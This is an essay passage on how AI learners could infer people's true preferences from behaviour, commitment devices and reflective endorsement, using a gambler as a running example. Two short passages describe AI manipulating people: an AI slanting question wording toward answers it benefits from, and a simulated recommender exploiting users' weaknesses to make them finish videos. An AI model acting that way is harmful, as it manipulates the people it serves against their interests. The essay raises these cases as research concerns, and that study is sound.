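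If the learner assumes that Mara is close to optimal, it will lean toward concluding that she likes gambling. Starting from rewards it already knows is more promising. If it knows that she wants to avoid late fees, and she keeps paying her bills late, it can learn that she neglects the future and take that bias into account when interpreting her evenings. This works only if she has the same bias in the evenings as she does with her bills. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

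### Learning the answer directly

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, left out the planner. They trained a network to predict reward directly from behavior, using many examples of behavior paired with the true reward. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough network, its prediction converges to the average of the true rewards of people who behave that way, which is the best estimate possible from the behavior.

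They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. The demonstrators only gestured toward the goal, without picking anything up. A system trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. The method could even learn from demonstrators who consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as different goals led to different behavior. On the maps that Shah and colleagues had used, it scored nearly perfectly with every kind of simulated person.

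The woman who values gambling at +1 and the one for whom it is worth −4 behave the same way, so this method would average the two values. If the women in the training data with a month like Mara's were split evenly between the two kinds, the estimate would be −1.5. If only one in ten were harmed, it would be +0.5. Averaging is sensible under uncertainty, but it relies on someone having labeled the training data correctly and on Mara coming from the same population as the women in it.

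Schwarzer and colleagues had correct labels because they wrote the simulations. Nobody can write down the true reward function of Mara or any other gambler. The researchers suggest estimating the labels from people's stated preferences or facial expressions, but treat this as an open problem. If the designer used questionnaires, the network would learn to predict gamblers' answers, and the designer would be assuming that those answers show what gamblers value.

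### People who are still learning what they like

Some mistakes go away with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who watches films from every genre before finding out that she likes thrillers most. Her early choices are misleading, but an AI observing her can still learn something about her preferences if it assumes that her choices improve.

One version assumes that the person has no regret in the long run, which means that her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks toward zero. A learner can then identify her best option, essentially by copying her last choice, but it can't find out how much she values the others. Someone who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and hate everything else, or like all films equally and never bother to switch.

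The other version assumes that she is noisily rational about her current estimate of what she likes, and that this estimate approaches the truth. If the learner knows α and fixes the total of the rewards, it can then recover the strength of her preferences as well as their order, with an error that shrinks as it observes more of her behavior.

Both versions assume that people learn from experience to correct their mistakes. This is plausible for films, but critics of rational addiction deny it for gambling. If Mara has gambled on two evenings in three for years, the noisily rational version implies that she has learned she likes gambling. The no-regret version fits her only if she is indifferent, since someone who kept improving would by now gamble either every evening or never.

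### What economists hold fixed

Economists have faced the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and finds that they have arrived at similar mathematics, including the formula for the noisily rational model.

The economists' model and the noisily rational model use the same formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' model, the person always chooses optimally, and her choices look random only because she knows things that the economist doesn't. On the ten evenings when Mara stays in, she may have a headache or a friend visiting. The noisily rational model treats those evenings as errors, while the economists' model treats them as good decisions. Both fit the data equally well, so researchers who use the same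 equation can disagree about whether she made any mistakes.

Rawat and Rust describe the ambiguity of rewards as a basic challenge for both fields. Economists usually resolve it through normalization, which means choosing the discount rate and the distribution of the unseen influences in advance and setting the payoff of one option to zero in every situation. If a person discounts at a constant rate that the economist knows, setting one payoff to zero doesn't change which plan is best, as long as her circumstances stay the same.

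Setting the payoff of staying in to zero can reverse the answer for Mara. She gains 6 units from an evening of gambling and loses 10 the next day, whether she gambles again or stays in. So a quiet evening is worse for her after a night of gambling than after a night at home. If the economist sets both quiet evenings to zero, the loss of 10 disappears from the estimates, and the estimated payoff of gambling has to change to keep fitting her behavior. Because Mara gives tomorrow half weight, that estimate becomes 6 − 5 = +1, with no loss the next day. Even a learner with exactly the right model of her bias would then conclude from her evenings alone that gambling is good for her.

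## What commitment devices and self-exclusion reveal

Mara's evenings of gambling can't by themselves show whether she likes it or keeps giving in to it. When she requests a ban, she is deciding whether to have the option of gambling at all. Economists call such a ban a commitment device, which is an arrangement a person uses to restrict or penalize her own later choices.

### Paying to have fewer options

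A consistent chooser wouldn't pay even a pound to be banned from a gambling site, because she could just not open it. A noisily rational person might pay a little, because she sometimes takes the worse option by accident and a ban would prevent that. But a learner that assumes Mara is noisily rational, and has watched her gamble, would infer that gambling is her better option and that a ban would only make her worse off.

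Suppose someone offers Mara a ten-evening gambling ban, starting tomorrow, and α is still 0.69. If she is noisily rational, she would gamble on two evenings in three without the ban, and each of those evenings would be worth 1 unit more to her than a quiet one. The ban would therefore leave her worse off by about 0.67 units an evening, or 6.7 in all. The odds that she signs are exp(−0.69 × 6.7), or about 1 to 100.

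If she has the present bias and knows it, she also expects to gamble on two evenings in three, but in advance she values each evening of gambling at −2. The ban saves her about 1.33 units an evening, or 13.3 in all, so she almost certainly signs. She is therefore about 100 times as likely to sign on this reading as on the other.

The signature is much less useful for choosing among the accounts on which Mara is better off without the site. She also has good reason to sign if she is in a hot state at nine o'clock, or if resisting temptation wears her out. The woman who enjoys gambling but underrates it every morning out of guilt has good reason to sign too.

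### Other reasons to sign

The ratio of 100 to 1 assumes that Mara signs only because of what the ban does to her evenings. But her partner may have threatened to leave unless she signed, or she may have been curious or thought the form was for a spending limit. A woman who likes gambling could sign for any of these reasons. The table shows how the evidence changes if such a woman sometimes signs. The last column is for a learner that starts with a one in ten probability that a woman with a month like Mara's has the present bias.

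| Chance that a contented gambler signs for some other reason | Probability that she signs | How strongly a signature favors present bias | Learner's belief in present bias after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 to 1 | 92% |
| 5% | 6% | 17 to 1 | 65% |
| 30% | 31% | 3 to 1 | 27% |

A longer ban doesn't remove this limit. A contented gambler would lose far more from a five-year ban than from missing ten evenings, so she would almost never choose one for herself. But if 5% of contented gamblers sign to placate a partner, a signature can't be stronger than 20 to 1 evidence against contentment, however long the ban is. Repeated signatures help only if they have separate causes, because a partner who insisted in March may insist again in June.

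How much a signature is worth therefore depends on how often people sign for other reasons, and field experiments give some idea of this.

### Smokers who put up their own money

For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that approached smokers in the street. The bank offered a randomly chosen group an account with no interest and no withdrawals for six months. Clients then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their savings if they passed and gave the money to charity if they failed.

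Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. A year after the offer, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find, with no savings at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how one counts people who missed the test.

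Signing this contract is weaker evidence than signing Mara's ban. A smoker who has decided to quit, and will, loses only the interest, so a consistent person might sign. One client told interviewers that he had joined to save for his wife's cancer medicine and thought he would have stopped smoking anyway. The difference between the randomly chosen groups is better evidence. If the contract had attracted only people who were going to quit regardless, offering it wouldn't have raised the number who quit. It apparently did, although Giné and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the weekly visits of the bank's deposit collector.

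### Rickshaw drivers who paid to be sober

A choice that costs money in every case is harder to explain away. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, offered one in an experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. The men typically drank every day, and for three weeks they visited an office each evening and took a breathalyzer test. One payment scheme gave a man 60 rupees if he had been drinking and 120 if he was sober. Some of the men could choose between this scheme and a fixed payment.

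When the fixed payment was 120 rupees, a man could never earn more by choosing the sobriety scheme, yet about half chose it. When the fixed payment was 150 rupees, he was sure to earn less under the scheme, and about a third still chose it. These men gave up at least 30 rupees a visit, a tenth of their daily earnings, and 90 rupees if they turned up drunk. Schilbach points out that Becker and Murphy's theory doesn't predict this, while Gruber and Köszegi's does.

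Confusion probably doesn't explain the men's demand for commitment. Surveyors checked that they understood the choice, and they made it three times over two weeks, with demand rising slightly if anything. Some may have wanted to please the researchers. Schilbach can't rule this out, but he notes that the stakes were large and that most experiments where participants could have the same motive find little demand for commitment.

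A learner could still read too much into these choices. The payments made men about 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober, but their total drinking hardly changed, because most of those who responded drank later in the day. Many of them told surveyors that they wanted to drink less overall, but they paid for help staying sober until the evening.

### How much phone use is a mistake

Mara's gambling could be what she wants or a mistake, but for many people gambling may be partly both. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much of social media use comes from each. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and used an app on participants' phones to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

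The researchers let a random group set daily limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them right away. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 89% set limits strict enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had them more than three weeks after the last survey. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of that time moved to other apps. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

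For three weeks, another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. So using the apps less made people want them less later, which is the habit formation central to Becker and Murphy's theory.

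Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results in a model where a lapse today takes up time and also strengthens the habit, which leads to more use tomorrow. They estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. It also comes from volunteers, who set limits with guidance from the surveys to match the amount of use they considered ideal.

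The same experiment included a cleaner version of the future-price test, in which the payments worked like a price rise announced three weeks ahead. During those three weeks, people cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day, roughly 12% of what the model predicts for people who take the habit fully into account. Most of the cut came early, though the model predicts it would come late. Yet people predicted the lasting effect of the payments quite accurately, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on it.

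A learner that applied the 31% estimate to everyone would be wrong about many people. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still value it highly. A learner that blocked the feed altogether would make most of these people worse off.

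### Gamblers on the register

Many people use Mara's device, self-exclusion. Gamstop (2026), which runs the British scheme for online gambling, reported in July that 614,738 people were on its register, and that new registrations in the first half of the year were 16% higher than a year earlier. May was its busiest month ever, with 12,236 sign-ups, according to *Gamstop saw record amount of self-exclusions*, from the trade outlet SBC News (2026). The football World Cup began in June, so some of these people may have been protecting themselves against a temptation they expected. News coverage or a burst of betting advertisements could also have prompted the sign-ups.

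The length of exclusion people choose is some evidence of why they signed up. Gamstop offers six months, one year or five years, and more than half of those on the register chose five years. Someone who was only curious, or who wanted to end an argument, could have picked six months. Among younger users, 38% chose six months, which Gamstop takes as a sign that they use the scheme to prevent trouble.

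How long people stay excluded is much harder to interpret. The Gambling Commission's *Self exclusions from April 2025 to 2026* explains that the count of active exclusions includes people whose chosen period is over but who haven't asked to leave. Online, their exclusion can continue for another seven years. Some of them want the ban, and others have probably forgotten about it or stopped gambling.

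Removals are ambiguous too. Australia's register, BetStop, had taken 54,859 registrations by the end of 2025, and 35,135 people still had active exclusions, according to the regulator's figures (ACMA, *BetStop*, 2026). The other 19,724 had either finished their exclusion or canceled it early, and ACMA combines the two. A newsletter that Gamstop sent to gambling companies in 2025 lists 20,626 registrations, 9,980 removals and 7,508 "reinstations" in one quarter, without defining the last two terms. If a reinstation means that someone left the register and came back, many people were moving in both directions, as one might expect if their preferences change during the day.

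How quickly a ban can be lifted would affect what a learner could infer from a request to lift it. If Mara could lift the ban at nine o'clock and gamble at five past, her request would show only that she wants to gamble at nine o'clock, which would add nothing to the learner's evidence. If she had to wait a week, she would be making the request as a planner, and it would be good evidence that signing up was the mistake.

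The learner can infer just as little from bets that Mara places despite the ban. On the present-bias account, she will still gamble on two evenings in three if a company lets her in, and companies sometimes do. The betting-information site MyBettingSites (2026), in *BetStop reaches 60000 registrations*, reports that one Australian operator let a person open a new account two minutes after learning that the person had self-excluded. A bet on that account would reflect the company's failure and would not be evidence that the gambler had stopped wanting the ban.

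### Commitment is popular when it's free

People usually don't pay much for protection against their own self-control problems, though one might expect them to if they really suffered from such problems. Schilbach cites an experiment on scheduling work in which 59% of American students were willing to restrict their later choices when it cost nothing, but only 9% when it cost 25 cents. His rickshaw drivers were unusual in being willing to pay. He suggests that their experience mattered, since they had been drinking for more than a decade on average and had little reason to be naive about it.

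Present bias explains part of the gap. Mara would pay for the ban today, at full weight, and benefit from it later, at half weight, so a ten-evening ban that saves her about 26.7 units in the long run is worth at most 13.3 to her today. A learner that measured the harm of gambling by what she would pay to avoid it would underestimate the harm by half. But present bias can't explain a drop from 59% to 9% at a price of 25 cents. Many of those students probably cared very little either way or hadn't thought about it much.

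### Signing up to do the opposite

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether people sign commitment contracts for reasons unrelated to self-control. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went often enough over the next four weeks. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. Most researchers would count people who chose the conditional payment as wanting commitment.

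The researchers then offered the reverse choice, between $80 for certain and $80 only if the person went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few people need help going to the gym less, but between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less. They tested whether people had mixed up the two offers or stopped paying attention, and concluded that neither explained the result. Their preferred explanation is that people misjudge the value of unfamiliar contracts. Others may feel some pressure to accept.

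The researchers also used a separate measure to check whether the signers were the people who thought they had a problem. If a woman expects to visit the gym 8 times, an extra dollar per visit is worth about $8 to her. If she would give up more than $8 to get it, she presumably wants the push to go. By this measure, people on average wanted to go more often than they expected to, but the measure didn't predict who signed the contracts. When the researchers told some members how often they had been going, and that members tended to overestimate their attendance, these members' demand for a push rose and their demand for the contracts fell.

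This last result makes sense, because someone who knows she will probably miss the target has good reason not to bet $80 on it. A ban like Mara's doesn't depend as much on willpower, so the same knowledge should make it more attractive. The errors do more to weaken her signature as evidence. If 30% of contented gamblers would sign almost anything put in front of them, as the gym figures suggest might be possible, the evidence from one signature falls to about 3 to 1 (last row of the table).

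Allcott and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply to their phone limits. People kept using the limits for 12 weeks, instead of accepting an unfamiliar offer once. Those who set tighter limits also scored higher on questions about addiction and wanted more strongly to cut down, a correlation missing from the gym data. And the people who were paid to cut down valued the payments highly enough to imply even larger self-control problems than the limits did. So a learner should give much more weight to a device that someone keeps using than to one they sign up for once, and Mara's self-exclusion would count for more if she renewed it when it ran out.

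### Commitments that fail

A commitment device can reveal a real wish and still harm the person who uses it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments, and clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for not keeping to it. On average the account raised savings a lot, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. Writing about the experiment under the name Anett Hofmann, John put the typical penalty at about a day's income.

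John's explanation is that clients knew about their self-control problems but underestimated them, so they chose penalties too small to work. Suppose Mara can set a penalty that she pays immediately whenever she gambles. At nine o'clock she gives later outcomes 50% weight, and gambling looks like a gain of 1 unit, so only a penalty above 1 would stop her. But if she expects to give later outcomes 55% weight, she predicts a gain of only 0.5 and thinks a penalty of 0.7 will be enough. She then gambles anyway and loses 4.7 units, compared with 4 if she had set no penalty.

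Carrera and colleagues estimated that people who signed contracts to increase their gym attendance lost an average of $8 to $19, depending on the target. Two thirds of the Filipino smokers who signed contracts failed their test, though some may have smoked less while trying. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, John's review of other studies found that often more than half of the people who adopted a commitment didn't follow through.

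These failures don't cancel the evidence. A client who defaults still wanted to save when she chose the plan, and present bias would lead her to default. But a learner could use the evidence badly. If it infers that Mara wants to stop gambling and offers her a penalty of her own choosing, she may end up poorer and still gambling.

### People who never sign

Most people who might use a commitment device don't, and a learner could wrongly conclude that they are content. Among the smokers who refused the bank's contract, 72% said they wanted to stop someday, and 16% said they wanted to stop now. In the largest wave of the experiment, about 11% of those who refused passed the surprise test a year later, compared with 8.5% of the control group (counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker). If refusing meant not wanting to quit, they should have done worse than the control group.

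A small amount of trouble is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that filling in the form is worth −3 units to Mara. If she likes gambling, she signs with a probability of about 0.1%. If she has a present bias and knows it, the ban is worth the trouble and she signs about 99.9% of the time. If she has the bias but is naive about it, the ban seems to offer her nothing, and the trouble lowers her probability of signing to 11%. So when she doesn't sign, the learner can practically rule out that she knows she has a present bias, but it remains almost equally likely that she likes gambling or that she is naive about her bias.

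How people encounter the device also affects whether they use it. Before the phone experiment, 34% of participants said they were "not at all" interested in setting limits on their apps. In a random group guided through setting limits during the surveys, only 11% never set one that would have bound them, so many people who hadn't thought they needed a limit used one when it was offered.

Gambling has a similar gap. More than half of the 1.3 million adults in Great Britain who score 8 or more on the gambling index are not on Gamstop's register, even if everyone on the register is in that group. Some of them gamble only in shops, some have put off registering for too long, and some have never heard of the scheme. A learner that took their absence from the register to mean they were satisfied with their gambling would make its most confident errors about the people with the most serious problems.

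### When the planner is the problem

All of this assumes that the learner should trust a person's judgment at the time of signing. But a woman with anorexia might plan every morning to eat almost nothing, then get so hungry by evening that she orders a meal, which she later regrets. To keep to her plan, she might delete the delivery apps, give away the food in her kitchen and pay a friend to refuse her dinner invitations.

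A present-bias model would treat her meals as lapses, just as it did the breakfasts of the man who resolved to get up at five. A learner using this model would help her starve. If she made more commitments, it would become more confident that the meals were lapses, because the model predicts that someone who knows her own weakness will make commitments.

The difference between the two women is that if their commitments succeed, Mara keeps her rent money and the other woman becomes dangerously ill. Nearly everyone would say the second woman should follow her hunger rather than her plan, but a learner can't infer that from the commitments themselves. It needs some other reason to trust what Mara wants in the morning and overrule what the other woman wants then.

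## Whether reflective endorsement marks the true preference

One reason to trust Mara's morning wish over her nine o'clock urge is that she approves of the wish and not of the urge. When she thinks calmly about her gambling and what she has lost, she wishes she didn't want to gamble. Approving of one's own desire after informed, calm thought is called reflective endorsement, and a learner could use it to decide which of Mara's conflicting desires to count as her preference. But the woman with anorexia may approve of her plan just as calmly, so reflective endorsement may not always mark the true preference.

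### Three addicts with the same habit

The best-known source of the idea is Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the drug.

Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions. A person has one when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He contrasts this with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to act on the craving, and might even arrange things so that he can't. A learner that recorded "he wants to want the drug" and gave him the drug would have misunderstood him.

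Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physical dependence, all of whom give in whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to stop. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to bring the craving back if it faded. The wanton can reason carefully about how to get the drug, and he may also want to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

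| Addict | Which desire he wants to win | Inference from drug use alone | Inference using second-order volitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to refrain | Prefers the drug | Prefers to refrain |
| Willing | The desire for the drug | Prefers the drug | Prefers the drug |
| Wanton | Neither | Prefers the drug | None |

Frankfurt thinks adults can be wanton about some of their desires, which is a practical problem for a learner. Mara may have strong views about her gambling and none about what she eats in front of the television. For the snacks, the learner would have to rely on her choices instead, or do without an estimate.

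Behavior can separate the willing addict from the unwilling one if both are offered a treatment that removes the craving, because the unwilling addict will accept it and the willing addict will refuse. The wanton could do either, depending on whether his desire to avoid the drug is stronger that day than his desire to take it. So accepting treatment, like signing up for self-exclusion, is evidence of a second-order volition but not proof.

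Frankfurt wanted to explain what it is to have a free will, not what is good for someone. He allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and that both of the unwilling addict's conflicting desires are his own. Frankfurt (2005) later gave a reason to take people's criticism of their own desires seriously. He said that people work hard to find out what they are really like and whether they can do anything about it, and that probably no other animal does.

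### Why the higher desire should win

Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Mara wants to gamble, wants to stay in, and wants to act on the desire to stay in. It isn't clear why the third desire should outrank the other two.

It also isn't clear at which order of desire the learner should stop. Mara might wish she worried less about gambling, which would be a third-order desire against her second-order one. If higher desires always win, the learner has to keep looking for a higher one. Frankfurt anticipated this and answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question remains at any higher level. Watson replied that stopping there is either arbitrary or an admission that the decisive commitment matters, rather than the order of the desire.

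Frankfurt later tried twice to answer, as Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In 1988 he compared the ascent to checking a sum. Someone can always add up the column again, but it's reasonable to stop when her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. In 1992 he relied instead on satisfaction, a state in which nothing in the person's mind inclines her to change her condition. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so the ascent ends there.

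I think the reply stops the regress, but it creates another difficulty for a learner. A gambler who has failed to quit ten times and no longer tries may also have no inclination to change. From outside, she looks like the willing addict. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, rejects the satisfaction account because it rests on the person's attitudes toward her own desires, and proposes an objective test instead.

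According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Frankfurt also came to think that a person can identify with a desire she considers trivial or doesn't endorse. So even if the learner worked out which desires are Mara's own, it still wouldn't know which ones she endorses.

Watson instead looks at what a person judges to be good. He takes a person's values to be the principles and ends she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. A desire can be strong without reflecting any value. His example is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees nothing good in drowning the child, so she doesn't weigh it against other considerations.

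A designer who followed Watson would ask Mara whether gambling is a good way to spend her evenings, not whether she wants to want to gamble, because Watson thinks that people mostly deliberate about what to do and seldom about which of their desires should prevail. The designer would also choose the right time to ask, because Watson warns that a desire can temporarily change what a person thinks is worthwhile. At nine o'clock, Mara might sincerely say that gambling is a fine way to relax.

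This avoids the ascent, since a judgment about gambling isn't a desire about a desire. But it relies on people having a clear conception of the good life, and Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people do. He later conceded, according to other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that someone can freely do a thing because it's fun without thinking it best. People probably often gamble for this reason, and a learner that counted only considered judgments of what is best would treat much of what people do for fun as a mistake.

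### Imagining the alternative fully

The philosopher David Lewis also relies on second-order desires, but he specifies when they count. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he identifies valuing something with wanting to want it. His example is a thoughtful addict who wants to be high rather than sober but wishes he wanted the reverse. On this account, the addict values sobriety. Lewis then defines a value, roughly, as whatever we would be disposed to value if we were as fully acquainted with it in imagination as possible.

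A person can know the facts about a choice without having imagined the alternatives. Mara may know exactly what she lost gambling last month and still never have pictured a year without it, including the dull first weeks and the money in her account at the end. If endorsement has to rest on imagining the alternatives, it can also be wrong. Perhaps the woman with anorexia approves of her plan because she can't imagine eating without fear.

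No observer can check how vividly someone has imagined something, and an addiction may make ordinary evenings hard to imagine. Lewis's condition also doesn't fully answer Watson. It explains why a desire formed after vivid imagining deserves more trust than one formed without it, but this applies equally to first-order desires. If Mara vividly pictured both kinds of evening and simply wanted the quiet one, the learner would have little need to ask what she wanted to want.

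Lewis notes that his definition raises the question of who "we" are. For a learner that serves Mara, the obvious answer is Mara. If "we" meant people in general, the learner could overrule her wherever her considered wishes were unusual.

### Counting the considered choices

One way to turn reflection into a procedure is to weight choices by how much time, information and calm the person had when making them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made several similar proposals. In a 2014 essay he described an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. An earlier proposal of his went further and defined an AI's goal as the conclusion a person would reach after deliberating for a very long time in ideal surroundings.

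Under a procedure like this, the learner would estimate what Mara would say about her 30 evenings if she had as much time to think as she wanted, rather than fit a reward function to them. The designer would only need to assume that people's errors shrink when they have time, information and calm, and wouldn't need a model of present bias, cues or temptation.

A gambling log consists almost entirely of quick choices, so the learner would need data from people who had faced the same decision twice, once in a hurry and once after reflection. From enough such pairs, it could learn how the two answers tend to differ and predict Mara's considered answer from her hasty ones. Considered answers could serve as the labels needed for Schwarzer and colleagues' method of predicting rewards from behavior. But nobody could check the learner's predictions of what people would choose after longer or better-informed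 reflection than anyone has managed. The designer also has to decide how much time and calm is enough, and Mara's answer may depend on that decision.

### Letting meta-preferences correct preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't separate errors from preferences, has proposed using people's views about their own choices to distinguish them. *Learning (meta-)preferences* starts with a person's revealed preferences and adds a bias term, counting something as a bias only if the person regards it as one. She may reject an influence on her choices, such as prejudice or worry, or want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time.

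Suppose Mara says she doesn't want her choices to depend on how close the temptation is. Her evening choices give gambling a revealed value of +1, and her answers to the morning app, when the temptation isn't close, give it −2. The bias term is therefore −3. Her meta-preference determines which influence to remove, but the learner still needs choices made without that influence to calculate the size of the correction.

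Meta-preferences can be wrong too. In a well-known story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser ordered apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waitress mentioned that there was also cherry. Most people would have a meta-preference against choosing like this, since the cherry pie shouldn't affect which of the other two is better. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks the same rule, because she would no longer want that slice if the largest one disappeared. She would defend her choice, so her meta-preference needs an exception, which has to come from a preference about the meta-preference itself.

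Armstrong's proposal lets higher-level preferences overrule lower-level ones. It stops after three levels of preferences about preferences because going further might cause convergence problems. This practical cutoff doesn't answer Watson's question about authority.

The AI needs evidence of what people think about their own motives, and most of that comes from what they say. Asking them directly is risky when the AI chooses the questions. A woman might answer "Do you want to be free of gambling?" differently from "Do you want to give up your one evening pleasure?", and an AI that benefits from one answer has a reason to prefer the wording that produces it. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests relying on behavior the AI can't influence, such as what she did over the past year, and estimating what she wanted then. But if the AI has to guess what she would have endorsed that year had someone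 asked, the same risk returns, because the AI chooses the imaginary questions.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, treat meta-preferences as one kind of the extra assumptions a learner needs. Examples include that moral values matter more than tastes and that the person would want to lose her unconscious prejudices. They think writing a full list by hand would be far too complex. The person could supply the list instead, but she can't disown an influence she has never noticed. A list of biases drawn from psychology has a similar weakness because it can include only those researchers have found so far, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

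A record of the urges Mara disowns would also be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day, aiming only to get the user to finish it. Users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences or if its tricks, like cliff-hangers, suit their weaknesses. A system that knew users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of the videos, compared with about 46% for one that always picked the video they would prefer. Counting what else users could have done with the time, the first system left them worse off by about 2.4 units per video, while the second left them better off by about 3.

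The simulation's main assumption is that tricks bring viewers no value, and the harm comes from the goal of finishing videos. Still, it supports Gorman and Armstrong's advice that an AI should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases first and deducing the values from them.

### Shame, asceticism and public virtue

Some people disapprove of their own desires only because others taught them to. Watson describes someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong, who feels a strong aversion to it although she sees no reason to stay married. He groups such attitudes with the appetites because they don't come from the person's own judgment, even though people express them in terms of values and feel guilty when they act against them. Mara's regret could be like this if her family taught her that gambling was wicked. An AI that treated her guilt as evidence of what she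 endorses would then end up enforcing her parents' opinions.

Calm reflection helps only if it lets her see that the guilt has no support. Someone whose upbringing instilled the guilt more thoroughly might calmly endorse it and give reasons. Watson raises the example of the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to want what it wants them to want. They might well have second-order volitions and act on them. He admits that the problem affects his own account as well as Frankfurt's. To exclude such cases, a learner would need to know how a person came to approve of a desire and have a rule for which histories disqualify that approval. Education and advertising both change what people approve of, so the rule can't simply exclude all approval that other people influenced.

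The reflective endorsement standard handles ascetic ideals more easily in one respect. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One is a celibate who thinks that sex is good but that a life without it is better for him. The other believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no reason to act on them. Both behave the same way, and each might say that he wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does.

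A learner should still describe the two men differently. The celibate gives sex a positive value that something else outweighs, and he would presumably reconsider if that something else disappeared, while the other man gives it no value. A learner could tell them apart by asking what each would lose if a pill removed the desire. The celibate might say that he had lost something, while the other man would be glad to be rid of it. But the other man's answer depends on his belief about the devil, and if that belief is false, a learner probably shouldn't take the answer as final. Informed reflection would presumably remove the belief, but then the designer has to decide which of people's religious and moral beliefs count as misinformation.

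Watson also warns against treating every appetite as foreign to a person's values. Many people value eating only because they get hungry, and would think it a loss to live on tasteless capsules and never feel hunger again. For them the appetite is part of what they value. A learner that removed a man's craving for pizza because it doesn't come from his judgment might take away something he would endorse having.

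Some people endorse in public what they don't want. Peeters imagines a student who envies a classmate's higher grade but decides to act on his wish to congratulate the classmate. Frankfurt would count this wish as the student's own, but Peeters suspects the student mainly wants to look like a good sport, to other people and to himself. He draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who argued that people who identify with only some of their motives are often deceiving themselves.

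Public statements are therefore weak evidence. Suppose 90% of people who want to give up social media would say so in public, but 60% of people who don't want to would also say it, because it sounds mature. Hearing the statement then raises the odds that the speaker means it by a factor of only 1.5. Private answers would be better evidence, though they don't help when someone has fooled himself. And if the learner corrects for posturing by checking what the person does when alone, it is again inferring his values from the behavior he says he disowns.

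The people who build the learner could add a bias. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, researchers who study ordinary people's intuitions have found that people usually exclude a rejected desire from someone's "true self" if the desire is bad, but tend to include it if the desire is good. So if a company paid people to label which of Mara's desires is the real one, their labels might mostly reflect whether they approve of gambling. The same habit may explain why nearly everyone sides with the anorexic woman's hunger against her plan, a verdict that may be right but isn't based on what she endorses.

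### Is there an inner rational agent?

Treating a person's considered choices as her true preferences assumes that she has definite preferences, which her errors obscure. Many behavioral economists try to work out what someone would choose if she had complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach, which they call preference purification, in a 2016 article. They think it pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in the inner agent.

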